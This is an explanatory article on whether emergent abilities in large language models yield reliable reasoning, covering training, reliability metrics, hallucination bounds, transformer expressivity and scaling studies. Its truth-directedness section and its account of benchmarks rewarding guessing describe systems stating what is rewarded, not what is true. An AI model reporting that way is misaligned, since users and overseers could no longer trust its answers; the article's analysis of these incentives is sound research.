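# Whether emergent capabilities in large models are sufficient for reliable reasoning

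## Capability, reliability and truth-directedness

In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which build software for checking mathematics, verified by computer a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that a mathematician had found with the help of AI (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that leading AI models still fail some elementary questions when asked them repeatedly.

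Large language models are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. Some have hundreds of billions or more adjustable numbers, called parameters. As developers have built bigger models and trained them for longer, the models have gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, including working through problems that take many steps. Whether those abilities are enough for reliable reasoning depends partly on how the models acquire them and partly on what "enough" means.

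### How a model learns to reason

Training begins with pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers the sum

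$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum is small when the model gave the actual text a high probability. It has no separate term for truth, so if most documents complete a certain sentence with the same mistake, the mistake is the better prediction.

The largest of the six open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and multilingual text. The report attributes most of a model's knowledge and general language ability to this stage. Developers then often continue training with the same objective on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) included examples of written-out reasoning in this second collection to prepare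 the model for later training.

The version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length then went through three training steps. It first imitated worked examples, then learned from pairs of responses in which one was better than the other, and finally underwent reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues saw gains at each step. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for this last method, which modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, a second model trained on people's preferences scores each response. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a simple check.

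The training program picks a problem with a known answer, and the model writes one or more attempts at it. A verifier, here a short program, compares each final answer with the known one and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a task such as following formatting instructions, the verifier instead tests whether the response meets the constraint. The training program then changes the parameters to make the successful attempts more probable. This reward is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result, whereas a process reward is given for each correct step. The method is now used for much more than sums with a known answer. In *K2-Horizon*, the model acts inside a software sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scores the result. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025),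 the leading companies train over many rounds and have not released full details of how they combine these stages.

A model with this training usually writes some intermediate text before its answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Given 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, and then answer 408. The model predicts the trace token by token, like everything else it writes, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The trace helps because the model can build on 340 and 68 instead of producing 408 in one step. An outcome reward puts no direct pressure on the trace to be faithful, meaning an accurate account of how the model got its answer, even though it can read like one.

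The benefit of writing out steps is a standard example of an emergent capability. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, noted that it appeared only in models trained with about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, which meant roughly 100 billion parameters at the time. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, found this to be the most used definition in the academic literature. "Larger" refers to scale, meaning the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it, although researchers dispute how much of the jump comes from the way they score the answers. Performance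 well above chance can still be unreliable. A model that goes from 25% to 60% on a test with four options per question has gained an ability by this definition, but it still gets two in five questions wrong. Dependable performance also doesn't require emergence, since a pocket calculator, an example in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), does arithmetic with functions that engineers built in.

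### Three readings of "sufficient"

The claim that emergent capabilities are sufficient for reliable reasoning could mean that a model with those capabilities can reach correct conclusions, that it reaches them every time and by valid steps, or that truth determines what it says. Evidence for one of these claims can provide almost no support for another.

Capability is what a model can do in at least some attempts. Suppose a shopper adds up the same pile of receipts in their head on two days, getting the right total on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. Monday's total shows that the shopper can do the sum, but anyone relying on Wednesday's total also needs to know how often the shopper gets it right.

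Reliability is how consistently a model is correct across repeated attempts and equivalent wordings, and how well its confidence signals its errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) arrived at a similar notion by surveying aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which here means only limiting the damage a failure does. They hold that all four are independent of raw capability, since a very capable system can be erratic and a less capable one can be dependable within its limits.

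One of their formulas shows how far the independence goes. If an agent (a model that takes actions, such as calling other programs) succeeds at a task in a fraction $p$ of its runs, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. This consistency helps engineers plan around known failures, but it isn't reliable reasoning, so the definition above asks for consistently *correct* answers.

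A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. But a model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, and a user still can't tell which answers to reject. For that, confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure this property separately and call it discrimination.

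Being right every time still leaves open how the model gets there. An inference is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the final answer is right. Take a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. The result, 1/4, is correct, and the pupil will get it as often as anyone sets the question. The step is nonsense all the same, as 13/39 makes plain: crossing out the threes gives 1/9, and the answer is 1/3. A verifier that compares final answers would reward the pupil's work on 16/64 exactly as it rewards proper division. (The opposite failure is possible too. From "all birds can fly" and "penguins are birds" it validly follows that penguins can fly. Valid steps preserve truth, but they can't supply it where a premise is false.)

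Truth-directedness is the degree to which a system's conclusions and statements depend on what it takes to be true, even when something else is rewarded. An accountant who correctly calculates a firm's results every quarter, by sound steps, may lack it. When the firm loses money, the accountant reports a profit because their bonus depends on one. The accountant's reasoning is sound, and greater skill would only make the calculation of the loss more precise.

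The definition suggests a test, which is to change the bonus while keeping the accounts the same. If the report changes, the bonus was governing it. If the accounts change and the bonus stays the same, a truth-directed report should change with the accounts. The phrase "by its own lights" matters because honest systems can be mistaken. A passer-by who misdirects a tourist because of an outdated map is truth-directed but wrong, and needs a better map. The phrase also makes truth-directedness hard to test in a language model, since a tester has to establish what the model takes to be true before asking whether its words depend on it. Standard reliability scores don't attempt this. Rabanser and colleagues leave value alignment (whether a system's aims match people's values) outside their scope, and none of their twelve metrics tests whether a system still tells the truth when it is rewarded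 for saying something else.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Two measures, pass@k and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), quantify the gap between capability and reliability. A model attempts each task $k$ times. Pass@k is the share of tasks it solves at least once, and pass^k is the share it solves every time.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks in data analysis, traces pass@k to 2021 research on code generation, which it suits because a programmer can run tests on many candidate programs and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on jobs such as customer service, introduced pass^k for situations where consistency matters. Terminology varies a little. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), for instance, measures capability by the average success rate over single attempts, a stricter standard than one success in several.

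Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of solving a certain task, and its attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Then

$$\text{pass@}4 = 1-(1-0.9)^4 = 1-0.0001 = 0.9999,$$

$$\text{pass}^4 = 0.9^4 \approx 0.656.$$

The model will almost certainly solve the task at least once in four attempts, but it also has about a one in three chance of failing at least once. The gap between pass@k (the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (the probability that all k succeed) widens with more attempts, and by twenty attempts pass^k has dropped to about 0.12.

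In practice nobody knows the 0.9, and testers have to estimate from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, the estimates in *τ-bench* are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all the tasks. The formula for pass^k counts the ways of choosing $k$ successful runs and divides by the ways of choosing any $k$ runs. With nine successes in ten runs, pass^4 comes to 126/210, or 0.6, and pass@4 comes to 1, since any four of the ten runs include a success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts must leave the surroundings unchanged for later ones. If an agent deletes a file on its first run, the testers have to put the file back before the second.

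Raising a model's average benchmark score to the power $k$ can misstate its pass^k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs are often not independent, and even when they are, the average hides how success varies between tasks. For example, two models might each score 0.9 on a hundred tasks. If one has a 0.9 chance on every task, its pass^4 is 0.656. If the other always solves ninety of the tasks and never solves the remaining ten, its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 0.9. A user would quickly notice the difference, and could learn which tasks to avoid with the second model.

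Actual models fall between the two. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, running each task twenty times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of single attempts. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved practically none of them twenty times in a row (0.5831 to the twentieth power is about 0.00002). Instead, it solved 46.89% of the tasks every time, so most of its successes came from tasks it solved consistently. Kimi-K3 was much more erratic, solving 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time.

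A narrow gap between the measures can reflect consistent failure. On one group of 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, the model GLM-5.3-Flash had no gap over three attempts because it never solved any of the tasks.

Which measure matters more depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct attempt. A mathematician needs a proof only once, and if a proof checker can reject the bad ones, a hundred failures waste only computing time. A customer who asks about a refund gets whichever answer the model happens to produce, and usually has no checker. Both measures are only as informative as the check used to score the attempts. If that check covers only final answers, the pupil who crosses out the sixes in 16/64 gets full marks every time the question comes up, and the accountant passes every test in which no bonus depends on the result.

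## Mathematical results on what training can guarantee

### What next-token prediction rewards

The loss that pretraining lowers has a known minimum. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a text $x$ in the source of the training data, and $\hat p(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The average loss over the source is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log \hat p(x)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p).$$

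The first term, the entropy of the source, doesn't depend on the model, so training can't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the source's, and it is zero only when the two match. A perfectly pretrained model would therefore produce every text as often as the source does. This holds even though the model works token by token, because, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) explain in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

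Suppose that 70% of documents complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that assigns probability $q$ to "Canberra" and $1-q$ to "Sydney" has an average loss of $-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$ on that word. The loss is smallest at $q=0.7$, where it is 0.61. A model that assigned 0.99 to "Canberra" would be closer to the truth, but its loss would be 1.39.

Truth still has some indirect influence on what a model learns. If reference works nearly always have "Canberra" and the mistakes come from careless forum posts, a model that recognises the style of a reference work will usually complete the sentence correctly. The rules of arithmetic also make many true statements predictable from a few patterns. But the training objective rewards these regularities only because they help to predict text, and it would reward an equally common and regular falsehood just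 as much. Researchers have tested this implication with deliberately false training data.

Removing every falsehood from the training text wouldn't stop a model from generating false statements either. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write many such sentences, so a model that predicts text well should rate them as likely, but almost any new one it makes up will be false.

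### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and Vempala turned this observation into a lower bound on hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods a model generates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

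Their proof shows that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training source contains only valid ones. Now set a test in which half the items come from the source and half are random errors, and the task is to tell which are which. Any language model can serve as the classifier, by accepting a text if $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|E|$ and rejecting it otherwise. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of this "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong, and $\mathrm{err}$ the probability that it produces an error when it generates text. Then

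$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The classifier can accept an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. The classifier can also reject valid texts that the source produces. If the model and the source assign the same total probability to texts below the threshold, valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total, since each gets no more than $1/|E|$, and errors account for the rest.

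The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives the texts it accepts and the total the source gives them. Kalai and colleagues treat it as a measure of miscalibration, although it concerns the probabilities of texts, not the confidence a model states. They show that $\delta$ is also the size of the slope of the loss when the probabilities of all the accepted texts are scaled up or down together. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a flexible model that has finished pretraining should have a small $\delta$.

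For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all and is wrong on the valid half of the test. The bound is $2\times\tfrac12-\tfrac1{364}-0$, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often the model will name a wrong date. If the model always replies "I don't know", it makes no errors. But if the source always gives a date, $\delta$ is then 1 and the bound allows any error rate. Pretraining penalises this reply because it doesn't imitate the source.

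To estimate how often a model will face a fact it has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, work the same way. Let $\mathrm{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

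$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The facts that appear once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, and their number serves only to estimate how many are missing. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a billion training examples, the two middle terms take off about half a percentage point each, so a calibrated model errs at least 19% of the time. With a million examples, the third term alone takes off almost 12 points and the guarantee falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

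The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, because a larger model can't recall a fact missing from its training data. More data may also help less than expected. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many real collections, the share of items that occur exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

For facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, the singleton rate is near zero and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for hallucinations about things that follow rules, such as arithmetic. This matters a great deal for reasoning, because making a valid inference is much more like doing arithmetic than like recalling an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday. Models do make mistakes in these areas, but those need another explanation, such as the model representing the problem badly. In 2025, Kalai and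 colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace, spelled the word out and got the correct answer, 1.

The bounds depend on an unusual definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The later theorem separates valid texts from errors, but it assumes that the source contains no errors. Real sources contain many, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise actual error rates. They also limit their claim that errors are inevitable to models that have had only pretraining. Later training can break the match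 with the source. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### Why guessing pays, and a score that changes this

Later training could therefore teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual way of scoring models favors guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability $c$ of being right, guessing earns $c$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing is better whenever $c$ is above zero, even if the model is guessing someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The 1-or-0 outcome reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards creates the same incentive.

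Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. They also tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors.

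The remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Choose a threshold $t$ and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{c-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right then expects $0.8-0.6=0.2$ points from answering, and one with a 70% chance expects $0.7-0.9=-0.2$ and does better to abstain. At $t=0$ there is no penalty and the score is ordinary accuracy. With a penalty of 1 point, which corresponds to $t=0.5$, the SimpleQA results above come to about $-56$ points per hundred questions for o4-mini and $-5$ for GPT-5-mini. The order is reversed, though a program that declined every question would have beaten both with a score of 0.

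Error penalties are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to state the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. In February 2026 they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. The derivation assumes that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right and uses that estimate to decide whether to answer, but these models were overconfident.

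The researchers tested a simple consistency check in which each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. When the question stated the penalty, the check raised all four models' scores at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Under ordinary grading, it reduced errors but also accuracy, which fell from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who cared about accuracy rankings would have reason to leave it out. Developers can also build the penalty into the training reward.

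### Errors over many steps

A SimpleQA question requires one fact, but the answer to a reasoning problem may depend on a hundred steps. If each step has a 0.99 chance of being correct and the steps are independent, the chance that all hundred are correct is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. If a checker catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance that all hundred steps end up correct rises to $0.999^{100}\approx 0.90$. Over a thousand steps, that chance falls back to about 0.37, so a chain with this checker can be ten times as long as one without it and equally reliable. A 99% chance of completing a hundred steps correctly requires an uncorrected error rate of about one in ten thousand per step.

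These figures assume that every step has the same chance of success, regardless of the problem or the earlier steps. In practice, the chance varies. If a model never errs on half of its problems and has a 0.98 chance of success per step on the other half, its average is still 0.99 per step, but it completes a hundred steps correctly 57% of the time because its errors are concentrated in certain problems. Variation between steps in the same chain lowers the success rate instead. If one step has a 0.5 chance of success and the other 99 each have a 0.995 chance, the average is again 0.99, but the chain succeeds only 30% of the time.

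Errors can also cause further errors, which Kalai and colleagues call "snowballing" and list among the proposed causes of hallucination. Snowballing doesn't change the chance of an error-free chain, because it starts only after the first mistake, but it gives a checker more to correct. If the checker is the same model, it may also share the misconception that caused the mistake, so it could catch nine in ten random slips and still miss most of the errors that matter.

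The share of correct final answers may differ from 0.37 because a model may go back and correct a mistake, the faulty step may be irrelevant, or two mistakes may cancel out. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Longer chains of reasoning carry more risk, but some problems require them. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing their input through a fixed number of layers. Many operations run in parallel within a layer, while the layers run one after another, so the number of consecutive operations in one pass stays the same however long the problem is.

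Earlier theorems showed that the problems a transformer can solve in one pass all belong to a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve. If some widely believed conjectures are true, this excludes ordinary tasks such as following a ball under five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, or deciding whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets.

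A reasoning trace lifts the limit, because the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, so it only has to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain depends on how the trace length grows with the input length $n$.

| Length of the trace | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| No trace | At most those in TC⁰ |
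| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most those that a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Includes following any system with finitely many states, such as the cups |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly those that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of $n$ (the class P) |

They found no specific problem for which a logarithmic trace would help. For the longer traces, their proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and uses attention to look back through the trace for what the machine last wrote in the place it needs to read.

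The construction requires an idealised form of attention, a small change to how transformers normalise their internal values, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that a trace lets a transformer with finite precision and a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems. The limits on a single pass apply to inputs of unlimited length, so they don't prevent a large model from following twenty swaps without a trace.

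These theorems concern what some setting of the parameters could achieve. They don't establish that pretraining or reinforcement learning will find that setting, or that a trained model will carry out each step correctly. A transformer that follows the cups by writing a hundred positions could get any of them wrong. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

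### Claims that error is inevitable

Some theorems apply to every possible model. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and a ground-truth function $f$, which gives the single correct answer to each input. The proof considers any collection of models $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ that a computer program could list one by one, including every state that each model passes through in training. It numbers all possible inputs $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ and defines $f(s_i)$ as some answer that differs from the answers of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$. Model $h_5$ is then wrong about $s_5$ and every input after it, and every other model is likewise wrong from its own number onwards. Better training can't help, because the list already includes the better-trained model.

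The argument is correct, but it builds $f$ specifically to contradict the models and gives no reason to think that the true answers in medicine or geometry behave like this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless presents such results as a ceiling on what scaling can achieve. Its own proof that each model errs infinitely often is faulty because it matches input number $k$ with model number $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always $k$, so it contradicts each model only once. Xu and colleagues' version avoids this problem.

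Mohsin and colleagues also give an argument about a real question, whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Suppose a model answered yes or no and was wrong about only finitely many programs. Adding a table of the right answers for those programs would create a procedure that answers correctly for every program. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

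A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error. Suppose half of all questions are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question longer than twenty characters is wrong about infinitely many questions, but only about one in a million of the questions it receives is that long. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this reply to the impossibility theorems. They prove that, for any ground truth and any distribution of questions, some training procedure can make the probability of error as small as one likes, given enough correct examples. They conclude that when hallucinations are a problem in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault, not the limits those theorems establish.

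This is a good answer to the impossibility claims, but it gives little reason to expect reliable reasoning from actual models. The procedure in the proof is a "rote memorizer" that stores every question it has seen with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. An alphabet of 27 symbols allows about $4\times10^{28}$ different questions of twenty characters, whereas the largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on about $1.5\times10^{13}$ tokens. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge, and they don't propose the memorizer for practical use.

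None of the worst-case results gives an error rate, because that depends on how often people ask each question, which these theorems leave out. The singleton bound includes a distribution of questions, but it assumes that people ask them in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Someone who mostly asks about celebrities' birthdays will see fewer errors than the bound suggests, and a genealogist asking about obscure people will probably see more.

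Another objection is that a model doesn't have to answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) disputes Xu and colleagues' decision to count every error as a hallucination, and notes that a model could avoid many supposedly inevitable hallucinations by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of their work, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

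A system that always abstains never hallucinates, but it is useless, so *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how large a class of questions a system can answer without any errors. If a model's confidence doesn't clearly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, abstaining can also withhold many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding the less confident answers means discarding 52% of the correct ones.

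## Studies of how abilities change with scale

Researchers give the same tests to models of different sizes and plot each model's scores against the computation used to train it, because none of these theorems predicts which abilities a model of a given size will have.

### The original evidence for sudden jumps

In 2022, Wei and colleagues gathered plots of test scores against model scale from earlier work. Eight of them show a jump in scores for models given few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples followed by a new problem. On a test of short additions, subtractions and multiplications, scores stayed close to zero until models reached 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did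 much better.

Results on Word in Context show why people found these curves persuasive. The test measures whether models understand what a word means in a particular sentence, and GPT-3 failed it even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance without the changes they had suggested. A model may therefore fail a task only because it is too small. Wei and colleagues add that better training data can lower the size at which an ability appears.

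Their list also includes a model's ability to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that the answer is true, which matters for reliability. This way of measuring a model's confidence worked better than the standard method only in the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if every token is right, so the chance of a point is roughly the product of the chances for the individual tokens, as with the steps of a long argument. If a model's loss on each digit of a five-digit sum is $\ell$, it gets each digit right with probability $e^{-\ell}$ and the whole answer right with probability $e^{-5\ell}$.

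The table follows an imaginary family of models whose loss per digit halves with every tenfold increase in parameters.

| Relative size | Loss per digit | Chance a digit is right | Average wrong digits out of five | Chance all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
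| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 78% |

As the models get larger, the number of wrong digits falls steadily. The exact-match score hardly moves at first and then climbs quickly, although nothing sudden has happened inside the models. A small test exaggerates the effect. On a hundred questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and a tester might conclude that it couldn't add at all.

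Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped as the models grew, but when the researchers counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found possible jumps in ability as models grew under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for most of the jumps that earlier researchers had labelled by hand. The team also created apparent jumps in networks that process images. One set of networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but the improvement looked abrupt when the team counted only reconstructions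 whose error fell below a chosen cutoff.

The smooth score doesn't suit every purpose. An invoice total with four correct digits out of five is wrong, so someone who needs the right total cares about the last column of the table. On this explanation, the score in that column jumps once errors are rare enough for some answers to be entirely correct, which can happen while the model is still unreliable. When the imaginary model gets 14% of sums right, it still gets more than one digit wrong in a typical sum. To get 99% of the sums right, the family would need a loss of about 0.002 per digit, which would take between four and five tenfold increases in size beyond the bottom row. Longer answers would require even larger models, since the largest model in the table would get a twenty-digit answer entirely right only 37% of the time.

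### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They agreed that exact match could hide gradual progress, but called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long string of correct tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading is abrupt too. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 24% to 26% while the other three options stay roughly level, its answer changes from wrong to right. When they rescored LaMDA's answers by these probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They said they hadn't ruled out emergent abilities in general.

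Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remained after this kind of rescoring. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals. They also did 28 training runs with smaller models, on up to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same text collection, tokenization and architecture, so their losses were comparable.

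Models of different sizes performed about equally well on twelve sets of questions when they had the same loss. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the beginning of training. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set and two sets of school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The probability the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold on the two exam sets.

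Du and colleagues analysed the Brier score, the measure Schaeffer and colleagues had used for LaMDA. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that guesses by giving 25% to each of four options scores $0.75^2+3\times0.25^2=0.75$. In the experiments, the score improved before the threshold but was still no better than 0.75. A model can improve in this range by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without learning anything about the questions. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence against a jump unless it also drops below the score for guessing.

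The threshold depends mostly on the three larger models, since the 28 smaller runs stayed close to chance on those four sets. The value of 2.2 does not apply to a model trained on different text or with different tokens. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small models that learned to continue number sequences. Each ability appeared at about the same loss in models of different sizes, with one exception in the smallest model. Neither result predicts the loss at which a new ability will appear. Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee of further thresholds at larger scales.

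### Learning from the examples in the prompt

Another problem with the early studies is that their few-shot prompts contain solved examples. A model may learn a task from these examples (in-context learning) without having acquired the ability during pretraining. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva et al., 2024) tested this by removing the examples. The study used 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier work had labelled as emergent in GPT-3, and models from four families with between 60 million and 175 billion parameters.

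Without examples in the prompt or extra training to follow instructions, the largest GPT-3 model showed a clear jump on only two tasks. One involved the grammar of nonsense words and the other tested knowledge of Hinduism, so neither required reasoning. Scores on two more tasks rose slightly above the 50% chance level. When the researchers put the examples back and used models trained to follow instructions, they reproduced the earlier jumps. They suggest that instruction training works by letting a model use in-context learning even when the prompt contains no examples.

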